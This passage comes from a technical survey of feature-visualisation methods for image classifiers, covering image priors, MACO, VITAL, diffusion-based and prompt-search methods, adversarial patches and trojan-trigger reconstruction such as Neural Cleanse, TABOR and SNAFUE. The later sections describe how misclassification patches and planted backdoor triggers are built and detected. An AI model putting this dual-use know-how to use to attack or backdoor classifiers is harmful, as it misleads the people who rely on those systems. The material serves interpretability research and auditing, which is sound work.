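The solution is $(2.2,\,1.8)$, with an activation of 8.4. The unit is still three times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but the image is now almost uniform, so a reader might conclude that the unit responds to overall brightness.

We can describe the image by its average, $m=(a+b)/2$, and half its contrast, $d=(a-b)/2$. The penalty leaves $m$ at 2 and cuts $d$ from 1 to 0.2. It removes most of the fine detail, whether the detail came from noise or from something the unit responds to.

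### Early priors

*Total variation*, a standard early penalty, encourages smoothness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels across the whole image. Other early methods blurred the image at every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers that together gave more recognisable images than earlier versions of the method. Fel and colleagues point out that penalties and blurring also suppress edges, which are genuine high-frequency features. One remedy was a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges. Another was to smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail could still build up if it persisted in the gradient across steps.

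**Random transformations** work differently. Before each gradient computation, the method shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, so the search maximises the average activation over these changes:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f(\tau(x))\right].$$

Static that depends on exact pixel positions stops exciting the unit when the image moves by a pixel, whereas an eye or a wheel still excites it. In the two-pixel image, the only possible shift swaps the pixels. Averaging the activation over both positions, $3a+b$ and $3b+a$, gives $2a+2b$. This moves the optimum to $(2,2)$, where the original unit's activation is 8. The image loses all its contrast, including the part that reflected the unit's real preference for $a$. In a large image, small shifts mostly remove contrast in details smaller than the shift.

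*Feature Visualization* combined random transformations with a Fourier parameterisation, which treats an image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The waves range from gradual changes in brightness across the frame to stripes one pixel wide. The method gives low frequencies a larger weight, so each step changes coarse structure much more than fine detail.

For two pixels, the waves are $m$ and $d$, and the objective with the size penalty becomes $4m+2d-m^2-d^2$. With a step size of 0.25 and a weight of 0.1 on $d$, the search reaches about $m=2.00$ and $d=0.05$ after ten steps, giving the image $(2.05,\,1.95)$. The optimum is still $(3,1)$, and the search would get there if it ran long enough, so the new coordinates act as a prior here only because the search stops early. A real network's objective has many peaks, and the coordinates also affect which one the search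 climbs.

Another parameterisation is a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The search adjusts the network's weights. Nearby coordinates tend to get similar colours, so the pictures have a smooth, flowing style that comes from the CPPN and not from the unit.

Zhu and Cangelosi applied a Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a *vision transformer* (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches. For all four networks, the pictures for the ladybug logit had red and black spots. Pictures from MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the object several times, while the ViT's were more diffuse. These methods all work without a generator or a bank of images, but they make fine, irregular detail hard to produce, whether or not a unit responds to it.

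**The diversity objective** deals with the problem that a single picture may show only one of the things that excite a unit. *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a penalty for similarity between them. For each image, it records which pairs of channels in a layer are active in the same places,

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{\text{positions } p} h_i(p)\,h_j(p),$$

and it penalises the cosine similarity between these tables for every pair of images. This is how it produced the varied pictures that identified the fur detector. The pressure to differ can also introduce irrelevant details, so a new element in one of the pictures still needs a separate test.

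*Prototype Generation*, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is a more recent method with weak priors. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes it as optimising pixels directly, with a minimal penalty on high frequencies, random affine transformations (such as shifts and rotations) and a diversity objective. It uses no outside data, so no image generator could have added an object to the picture. The method can in principle draw anything, but an unusual trigger may not appear if the network has learned many natural features for the same class. The competition report says that finding one would probably take larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight.

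### MACO

These hand-written rules worked less well as networks grew. Fel and colleagues report that *Feature Visualization* needed about a dozen kinds of transformation for VGG, an older classifier, and that no number of them is enough for modern classifiers. They used the Fourier method to synthesise ten images for each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet logits. On average, these images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do, so the high-frequency noise had clearly returned. Still, Zhu and Cangelosi got spotted pictures from a ViT, so it may be too strong to say that the method fails on modern networks.

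Fel and colleagues responded with *magnitude constrained optimisation*, or MACO. Each wave in an image has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

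Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ recombines them into an image. The search has half as many numbers to adjust and no penalty weight to tune. It can't build up high-frequency static, because the total strength of each frequency never changes.

With two pixels, a phase is a plus or minus sign. If natural images had average magnitudes of 2 for $m$ and 0.2 for $d$, MACO could produce only four images: $(2.2,\,1.8)$, $(1.8,\,2.2)$ and their negatives. It would return the first, which has the highest activation, 8.4. This image correctly shows that $a$ matters more than $b$, but its contrast comes entirely from the natural images.

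MACO still alters the image randomly, by adding noise and by cropping and enlarging a region that covers about a quarter of it on average. Fel and colleagues measured what each part contributes on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They scored realism with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

| Version | Logit | FID |
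|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| MACO without transparency mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| … and without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| … and without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Crops and noise make the pictures more realistic but more than halve the logit, the same trade-off as in the two-pixel example. More realistic pictures don't always have lower logits, though, since full MACO has both a higher logit and a better FID than the full Fourier method.

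The *transparency mask* in the table only affects how the picture is displayed. MACO averages the gradients from all the steps and fades out regions where they were small. The mask is useful because the fixed magnitudes force the picture to contain a natural amount of detail overall, even if the unit responds only to a small object.

MACO needs no outside data except the average spectrum of natural images. It cannot produce an image whose spectrum is very different from that average, such as a plain grey field or regular fine stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that informative images, including those of spurious features, may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

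The choice of unit can matter as much as the prior. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to synthesise an image for the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave this image the same label as in the original prediction 92% of the time, but a ViT did so only 11% of the time. Using the six most important SAE latents instead raised the ViT's figure to 99% but lowered ResNet-50's to 83%. Part of the difficulty with vision transformers is therefore probably that their neurons mix several features, which no image prior can fix.

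### Learned generators

The alternative is to search for an input $z$ to a learned image generator $G$ that maximises $f(G(z))$. The drawback is that part of the image may come from the generator rather than the network being interpreted.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the second pixel was twice as bright as the first in every image the generator learned from, so it can only produce images of the form $(z,\,2z)$. With the same size penalty, the search maximises $5z-2.5z^2$ and returns $(1,2)$, with an activation of 5. The second pixel is brighter in this image even though it matters less to the unit.

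A generator can hide a fault in the same way. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) synthesised images to maximise the bee logit of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. An older method, whose generator was trained on images like those used to train the classifier, produced bees, while their method, which uses a more general image model, produced flowers without bees. Someone who saw only the bee images would not learn that flowers alone could raise the logit.

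### VITAL: matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class logit, the references are random training images of the class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the patches of training images that excite it most, so the method begins with a dataset search.

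VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has the activations $(5, 9, 6, 8)$ at four positions in the synthetic image, perhaps because the same pattern repeats across it, and $(0, 7, 1, 0)$ in a reference image. VITAL sets the target for each position to the reference value of the same rank. The lowest two, 5 and 6, get a target of 0, the 8 gets 1 and the 9 gets 7, so the targets are $(0, 7, 0, 1)$. The mean squared difference from the targets is 28.5, and gradient steps on the pixels reduce it. The strongest position stays strong and the others fade, which removes the repetition. With several references, VITAL averages their sorted values first.

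Matching all of the reference images' activations would also copy their backgrounds. If most references for a beak detector show birds on grass, the channels for grass are active too. For internal neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its *relevance*, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron, computed with a saliency method called layer-wise relevance propagation. If the grass channels contribute nothing to the beak detector, they don't affect the comparison.

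Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of those from the Fourier method. Raising a logit doesn't guarantee the label, because another class's logit may rise even more. But this test favours VITAL, because the layers VITAL matches include the network's last block, just before classification. A fairer test uses CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. People also found VITAL's pictures easier to interpret.

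MACO's scores depend heavily on the set-up. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images MACO made for a ResNetV2. Those images were 512 pixels wide, while Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 pixels.

VITAL needs no image generator, but it needs real reference images and can hardly produce features missing from them. If every reference for the hammer class shows a hand, an image synthesised to match them will tend to show one too. VITAL is therefore better suited to summarising what a unit responds to in known data than to searching for failures outside it.

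### Searching over prompts

A *diffusion model* generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. A *text-to-image* model does this guided by a written prompt. Several recent methods keep the image model fixed and search for a prompt from which it generates pictures that excite the unit.

**DiffExplainer**, the method of Pennisi and colleagues, searches over a *soft prompt*. A text encoder represents each word as a list of numbers, and DiffExplainer adjusts such a list directly, without requiring it to match any real word. At each step of the search, the diffusion model draws a picture from the current prompt and fresh random noise, the classifier computes the activation, and DiffExplainer backpropagates the gradient through both models to update the prompt. With fixed noise, the search would find a prompt that works for only one picture. Ordinary diffusion can take hundreds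 of steps to draw each picture, so DiffExplainer uses a faster variant that needs fewer than ten.

The result is a prompt that can generate any number of pictures. A user can also fix part of the prompt, for example by starting it with "A texture of" to search for textures that raise the logit. Pennisi and colleagues warn that the search is unstable and gets stuck from some starting points, producing unclear images.

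The diffusion model also learned from a collection of captioned images, so the paper's claim that searching over text frees its method from the limits of an older generator's training data seems too strong. The collection is broader, which lets the method draw flowers for a bee classifier, but it still can't draw what no prompt will make the model produce.

**DEXTER** (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over real words, so a person can read the prompt as well as look at the pictures. It starts with a sentence that has blanks in it. BERT, the language model from the earlier dataset-search experiment, fills the blanks, and Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence. DEXTER adjusts a soft prompt in front of BERT's input, which changes the words BERT chooses. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, a standard approximation that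 lets the gradient through.

In early experiments, the gradient that reached BERT's input was too small for the search to make progress. DEXTER therefore records which word has worked best in each blank, on average over all attempts so far, so that a single picture doesn't determine the choice. It also trains the soft prompt to make BERT predict that word. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this extra objective on 30 ImageNet classes, half of them with mainly spurious features, using 100 pictures per class. When prompts had several optimised words, an average of 75.4 pictures per class activated the target class with the extra objective, compared with 11.8 without it.

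Using only the class name as the prompt scored 64.7. For classes with core features, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER's prompt (86.4 against 87.9). DEXTER's prompt did much better for classes with spurious features (63.0 against 43.1). One would hope for an improvement there, because a class name alone is unlikely to mention a spurious feature.

Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER "data-free" because it needs neither the classifier's training data nor any labels, but it relies on BERT, CLIP's text encoder and Stable Diffusion, which were all trained on large datasets. DEXTER can only use words in the vocabularies of both BERT and CLIP, and can only show what Stable Diffusion draws for them. The search takes about ten minutes per class. *ProDG* (2026) takes a similar approach with the newer image model FLUX, for settings such as healthcare where the training data can't be accessed.

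**LINE** does without gradients. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model guess what excites a neuron and test each guess on synthetic pictures:

1. LINE runs 50 ImageNet validation images from each of the 1,000 classes through the network. It puts the five class names with the highest average activation on a scoreboard, along with five random ones, and scores each on synthetic pictures.
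2. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" have scored well, it might propose "red fruit".
3. The image model SDXL draws five pictures of the concept, with varied angles and lighting.
4. The concept's score is the neuron's average activation on these pictures, and goes on the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one last concept that generalises the top three, and LINE returns whichever concept has the highest score.

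For one neuron, the first scoreboard contained "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search later found "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so LINE kept "weightlifting". The method requires only the neuron's activations, not the network's weights, and it records every failed guess.

For an average of 25% of neurons, the winning concept was one that the language model had proposed. For the other 75%, it was an ImageNet class name from the initial scoreboard, so the synthetic pictures mostly confirmed the result of a dataset search. The initial scoreboard can also limit what LINE finds. Zaigrajew and colleagues partly blame it for low activations on "graduation attire", a hard-to-describe feature unrelated to the class names.

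LINE can only synthesise images of concepts that its language model generates and its image model can depict. "Weighted axis", for instance, was too abstract for SDXL. If a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, LINE may also keep refining one and never explore the others.

### EnergyDPS: steering diffusion by activation

Zhou and colleagues argue that words are a bottleneck. Many SAE latents respond to a fine visual detail that has no name, and no prompt may produce quite the right pictures. Their own method, *EnergyDPS*, uses a diffusion model without a prompt and steers it by the activation itself. At each step of the denoising, it

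1. predicts the finished image $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$,
2. takes the diffusion model's usual step to a slightly less noisy image $x'_{i-1}$, and
3. computes the unit's activation $s(\hat x_0)$ on the predicted image and moves the result uphill:

$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0).$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is a step size and $\beta$ is the strength of the steering. The last step is the same gradient ascent as in the original loop, but the diffusion model keeps moving the picture towards natural images. Different starting noise gives different pictures, which are approximate samples from the reweighted distribution in the previous section.

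Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large image model, using latents from an SAE variant they had trained on ImageNet. They randomly chose 100 strongly activating latents and tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the top four ImageNet images. They scored how good the pictures looked with two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM. In a blinded study, four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a common concept, from 1 to 4.

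| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

EnergyDPS reached nearly the same activation as MACO with much clearer pictures. The automatic scores are weak evidence of a better explanation, because they depend only on the image, and a beautiful picture unrelated to the latent would still score well. The human ratings are more relevant, but they came from only four people, and images can share a clear concept that is the wrong one for the latent.

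Images with very different content can activate a latent nearly equally. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered EnergyDPS by both a latent and a CLIP score for how well the image matched a fixed text. As they strengthened the CLIP influence, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the images changed considerably, but the latent's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They use this result to criticise methods that add a class objective when visualising an internal unit, as DiffExplainer does when it looks for spurious features. But any prior, including the diffusion model in EnergyDPS, is also a second influence on the image.

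EnergyDPS needs no text, so it can draw a detail that nobody has a word for. But it depends on a diffusion model trained on natural images, so like any method with a realistic prior, it is unlikely to draw a pattern that natural images don't contain. The SAE also needs training data. EnergyDPS is slower than MACO and uses more memory, because each picture takes many denoising steps and each step needs a gradient through the network.

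## How image features are synthesised to trigger a wrong output

The methods so far synthesise a whole image that strongly activates a unit. A search for mistakes can instead synthesise a single feature, usually a small patch, that makes the network choose a particular wrong class when added to many ordinary photographs. Each photograph has a known correct label, so if adding the patch makes the network classify a garage as a "cicada", the network has clearly made a mistake.

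### An average over many photographs

Let $\delta$ be the feature, $x$ an ordinary source photograph and $y$ the chosen wrong class. A function $A$ pastes the feature into the photograph at position $l$ after a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. Most methods in this section solve some version of

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[-\log p_y\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\right]+\lambda R(\delta),$$

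where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$, and $R$ penalises features of an unwanted kind. The loss $-\log p_y$ is 0 when the network is certain of $y$, 0.69 when $p_y$ is one half, and 4.6 when it is 1%.

Minimising this average loss favours features that work across many photographs. A patch that raises $p_y$ to 0.5 in every photograph has an average loss of 0.69. A patch that gives 0.99 in half the photographs and 0.01 in the rest has the same average probability, but its average loss is 2.31.

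Synthesis for a single unit usually maximises the logit, but here the probability is a better target, because the wrong class has to score higher than the correct one. For example, if a photograph of a bee has a logit of 5 for "bee" and 3 for "fly", the probability of "fly" is 12%, ignoring all other classes. Adding a pair of wings raises both logits by 4, which leaves the probability at 12%. Adding some coloured balls raises only the fly logit, by 3, which increases the probability to 73%. Maximising the fly logit would therefore favour the wings, although only the coloured balls cause the mistake.

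In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) found that patches optimised to make a network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, a bit like traffic lights. Images synthesised for the fly logit alone showed little sign of these circles. Patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different again, so a patch's appearance depends on the source photographs as well as the target class.

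### Reconstructing a trigger with a mask

The methods with the weakest priors come from computer security, where the aim is to find out whether someone has planted a trojan. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, represent a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask determines how far the pattern replaces the original photograph:

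$$x'_{ij}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij}+m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

The search adjusts the mask and pattern by gradient descent. Its only penalty is the sum of the mask values, so it looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign photographs of every other class to the target class. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight of the penalty during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the photographs. The mask and pattern stay in the same place in every photograph, so the search does not average over positions.

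The auditor doesn't know which class a trojan targets, so Neural Cleanse repeats the search for each class and compares the mask sizes. A planted trigger acts as a shortcut, so its target class should need an unusually small mask. Suppose five classes need masks of size 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get 7.4. The smallest mask is 80 below the median, which is 10.8 times the corrected distance and far above the threshold of 2.

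The reconstructed trigger may look different from the planted one. In a face recogniser whose trigger was a white square of 576 pixels, the reconstruction was in the right place but had a mask size of only 171. Two other face recognisers had larger triggers, planted by a method that targets particular internal neurons. The reconstructions of these triggers appeared elsewhere in the image and were six to eleven times smaller than the originals. All of the reconstructions still caused the wrong output more than 97.5% of the time and activated the same internal neurons as the planted triggers. They are therefore enough to show that a network has a fault, and Wang and colleagues also use them to repair networks. But a person looking at one might not be able to tell what the original trigger was.

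Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, point out another problem, which is that the search returns something for every class, even in a network without a trojan. They examined these false alarms in a traffic-sign classifier, along with poor reconstructions of a real trigger, and added penalties for the forms they found:

| Unwanted form | What TABOR penalises |
|---|---|
| Too large | Non-zero values in the mask, and colours outside it |
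| Scattered | Differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Covers the main object | Failure to recognise the object when the masked region is blank |
| Includes irrelevant pixels around the real trigger | Failure to produce the target class from the trigger alone |

These penalties fit the trojans that Guo and colleagues expected, which were simple shapes in the corner of an image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) object that such methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

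Whether a result is a false alarm also depends on the purpose of the search. Guo and colleagues describe their false alarms as triggers of naturally existing trojans, and filter them out because nobody planted them. But an auditor who wants to know how an ordinary network fails may be looking for these triggers. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. They use the term "natural trojans" for spurious features, such as grass in pictures of cows, and warn that attackers could exploit them like planted ones. They also say that trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computation.

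Almost every method in this section needs ordinary photographs to paste the feature into, but the one in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) can start from pure noise. It searches for a mask and pattern that strongly activate the network's internal neurons, because some neurons in trojaned networks tend to have unusually high activations. A noise image has no correct label, so the result is a sign of a trojan but does not demonstrate a mistake.

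### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, synthesise a patch of fixed shape. They paste it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjust its pixels to raise the average log-probability of the target class. The patch can still work when printed. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed patch was placed beside the banana.

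Brown and colleagues also pasted in a picture of a real toaster as a control, which worked far less well than the synthesised patches. So the patches must have contained something more effective than an ordinary likeness of the target. They suggest that the patches work because a classifier has to label a scene by its most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the classifier than any real object.

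Another experiment kept the patch close to a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, and the patch retained much of its ability to trigger the wrong output. A person would describe this patch as tie-dye, but that description probably wouldn't explain why it works.

### Searching inside an image generator

To get features that people can describe, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues use BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. A generator computes a picture through layers, like a classifier in reverse, and their method adjusts the activations in one of those layers instead of the pixels. They call the results *robust feature-level adversaries*, where "robust" means that the feature triggers the wrong output across many photographs and under changes such as blurring, rotation and colour shifts.

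The synthesised features took three forms. The simplest is a square patch that covers one sixteenth of the photograph. The second is a changed region within a generated picture, made by replacing a block of the generator's activations while it is producing the complete scene. The third is a patch of any shape, made by cutting out whatever the second method changed most, and it can be inserted into other photographs. The square patches generally worked best.

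An auditor would learn very little from a patch that triggers the label "fly" by showing a fly, so the method can add three "disguise" penalties. The first uses BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, and is high when the patch looks generated. The other two use a separate classifier, and are high when its prediction for the patch is uncertain or when it labels the patch as the target class. Together, the penalties favour a patch that looks like a realistic example of something else.

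The last of these, the disguise penalty, is the reverse of a penalty in TABOR, which requires the trigger alone to produce the target class. Each suits its own purpose, but if the checking classifier has the same fault as the network under study, it will also label a fork as a cicada, and the disguise penalty will push the search away from the trigger the auditor wants. Casper and colleagues used other classifiers as the check, which avoids the problem for a trojan in a single network, but perhaps not for a spurious feature that those classifiers and the network under study learned from the same photographs.

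In a comparison of seven versions, patches optimised directly as pixels were the least effective, even though using a generator restricts the images the search can produce. Each version used 250 patches that the network did not label as the target class when shown alone. Real photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

The disguises were imperfect. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, and the network classified it as one at full size. But the bird also had some of a pufferfish's colours and markings, which may have become more prominent when the patch shrank and the crane's finer details disappeared. An auditor could therefore be wrong to conclude from this patch that the network confuses cranes with pufferfish.

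Perturbing the generator gives one patch per search. Casper and colleagues later developed a variant, RFLA-Gen, that finetunes the generator's weights until the patches it produces cause the target class on average. One search then supplies any number of patches, so it is easy to screen many and keep the best. An element that appears in most of the patches is also a better clue to what triggers the wrong output than an element that appears in one. However, a generator that always produced the single most effective patch would minimise the average loss, so a recurring element may reflect a narrow search.

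*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two further methods that competitors used to look for planted triggers. **RFLA-Gen2**, which set a new record on the competition's benchmark, also finetunes BigGAN, penalising patches that resemble the target class. It then compares the trojaned network with a benign one. For example, planting a fork trigger for "cicada" might make a network confuse cicadas with classes that look like forks. When the trigger is a natural object, RFLA-Gen2 checks whether the network's label for a patch is one of these newly confused classes. The comparison provides useful evidence in a competition, but someone auditing an ordinary network seldom has a fault-free version for comparison.

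**FEUD**, short for Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion, works in three stages:

1. It synthesises a rough patch by gradient descent, much like an adversarial patch. Penalties favour smoothness and contrast and discourage features of the target class.
2. CLIP produces a description of the patch.
3. A diffusion model redraws the patch, guided by the description.

FEUD produced the most realistic pictures in the competition, but its second stage can introduce errors. If CLIP describes an ambiguous smudge as a basket, the diffusion model may draw a convincing basket even if the network was responding to something else. A realistic picture is therefore no evidence that the description is right, and an auditor should paste the redrawn patch into photographs again to check whether it still triggers the wrong output.

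### SNAFUE: replacing the patch with real images

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, introduced SNAFUE, which the first section outlined and which uses synthetic patches only as a guide to natural ones. For a source class such as "photocopier" and a target class such as "printer", it goes through these steps:

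1. **Synthesise.** It makes ten robust feature-level patches that turn photocopiers into printers.
2. **Embed.** It runs the ten patches and a bank of 265,457 natural images through the network under study. For each one it records the activations in the second-to-last layer, a list of numbers known as an *embedding*.
3. **Weight.** It gives more weight to the synthetic patches that fooled the network best, and less to activations that vary a lot among the ten. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of $1-0.5/2=0.75$. If the standard deviation exceeds the mean, the weight is zero.
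4. **Match.** It keeps the 300 natural images whose embeddings point in the most similar direction to that of any synthetic patch. It leaves out images for which "printer" is among the network's ten most likely classes.
5. **Test.** It pastes each of the 300 into 50 validation photographs of photocopiers, at random positions, and keeps the ten that raise the probability of "printer" the most.

In this case the results included pictures of cats.

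Testing the entire bank on 50 photographs would take over 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes. Using the embeddings to narrow the bank to 300 images reduces this to 15,000. The embeddings of the natural images can be reused for every pair, because they don't depend on the source or target class. Since the embeddings come from the network under study, two images count as similar if that network represents them similarly, even if a person would not group them together.

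The results are easier to name because they are photographs of real things. If most of the ten show cats, a person can say "cats" without interpreting a distorted shape. Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the naming by having one model caption the images and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for a set of cats and a set of children, but for other sets the summaries included the objects and left out the quality they shared, such as being black and white.

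Unlike synthesis, SNAFUE can't produce a feature that is missing from the image bank, and it may miss one that is there. When Casper and colleagues added four planted triggers to the bank, SNAFUE returned only two of them among its top ten images. The filter in step 4 may be partly responsible, though they don't test this. It is meant to remove ordinary pictures of the target class, but it would also remove a picture of a fork that the network has learned to classify as a cicada.

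The gap between synthetic patches and natural images is clearest when the two classes are unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to make a network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did. For pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of 50,000 natural images worked that often. The image set may have lacked the right images for the clothing, or few real objects may cause this mistake and the synthetic patches worked through something else.

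Even real images can leave the cause unclear. For one pair of dog breeds, redbone and vizsla, Casper and colleagues found that the selected images variously shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which could have mattered.

Other recent methods start from features described in words. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) presents DiffEx, which uses a vision-language model to generate a hierarchy of possible features and a diffusion model to edit them into images. It then ranks the features, alone and in combination, by how much they change the classifier's logits. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search over text prompts that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Nobody has to interpret a strange patch, but these methods, like the prompt searches in the previous section, can find only features that words can describe.

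### Testing the feature with a real object

Suppose a synthesised patch looks like a fork and makes a network label many photographs as "cicada". The network may be responding to the fork shape, but it may also be responding to a faint texture that the search added, and the fork may come mostly from the generator. Like the static in the previous section, such a texture can have a large effect because many small changes add up. Random blurring and rotation during the search make such textures less effective but don't rule them out.

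A photograph of a real fork can test whether the shape alone causes the error, because it lacks the optimised texture. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues ran this kind of test for several of their patches. They looked for anything in the synthetic patches that resembled a real object, then pasted a natural image of that object into another photograph, which they call a *copy/paste attack*. The coloured circles in the bee patches suggested a traffic light, and adding one to a photograph changed the network's output from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly".

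This confirms that a traffic light can cause the mistake, but not that it usually does. For most attacks, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural images, and they show the six photographs out of 50 in which the probability of the wrong class rose most. To estimate how often forks cause the "cicada" error, an auditor would choose the fork pictures and the source photographs in advance and count every result. A suitable measure is SNAFUE's *success rate*, which is the share of photographs that get the target label with the patch minus the share that get it without the patch.

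The auditor should also paste in other objects. If spoons trigger the mistake as reliably as forks, the network may be responding to shiny metal or a long handle. A plain grey square of the same size is also a useful control, because a patch can cause a mistake just by covering the original object. TABOR's third penalty guards against the same problem.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If the synthetic patch works and real forks don't, the patch may rely on a hidden texture, or the fork association may be real but weak. At the planted fork trojan's success rate of about 31%, five independent tests would all fail about 16% of the time, and ten would all fail about 2% of the time. Pasted forks might succeed less often because they have unnatural edges and the wrong lighting. Photographing a real fork beside the object would avoid these problems but take longer.

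## How text is synthesised to excite a language model's internals

Gradient ascent on an image relies on small steps. A pixel can change from green to red through every shade in between, and the gradient gives the direction at each point. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that there are no such intermediate values between the words "green" and "red". A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a search has to jump from one token to another.

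### Searching between the tokens

A language model first converts each token into its *embedding*, a list of continuous values that the model learned for that token in training. An obvious approach is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings and then replace each optimised embedding with the nearest real token.

A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how this can fail. Each embedding has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the activation on a one-token prompt is $4u-u^2+v$.

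| Token | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 |
| C | (2, 1) | 5 |
| D | (4, 0) | 0 |

Starting from A, gradient ascent moves $u$ towards 2 and increases $v$ forever. If we stop it at $(2, 10)$, the activation is 14, far higher than any token can produce. The token nearest to that point is B, which gives no higher an activation than A, and the search misses C.

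Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, ran this kind of search on 924 neurons in BERT, using inputs with one free token. The optimised inputs had an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word. They were also unlike any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the closest one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular; "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

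Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explaining a neuron by real words is unfaithful, because words reach only about 3% of the activation it can produce. But the higher activations come from vectors that lie between word embeddings, and BERT never receives such vectors in ordinary use. For someone looking for text that causes a failure, only the activations that real words can reach are relevant.

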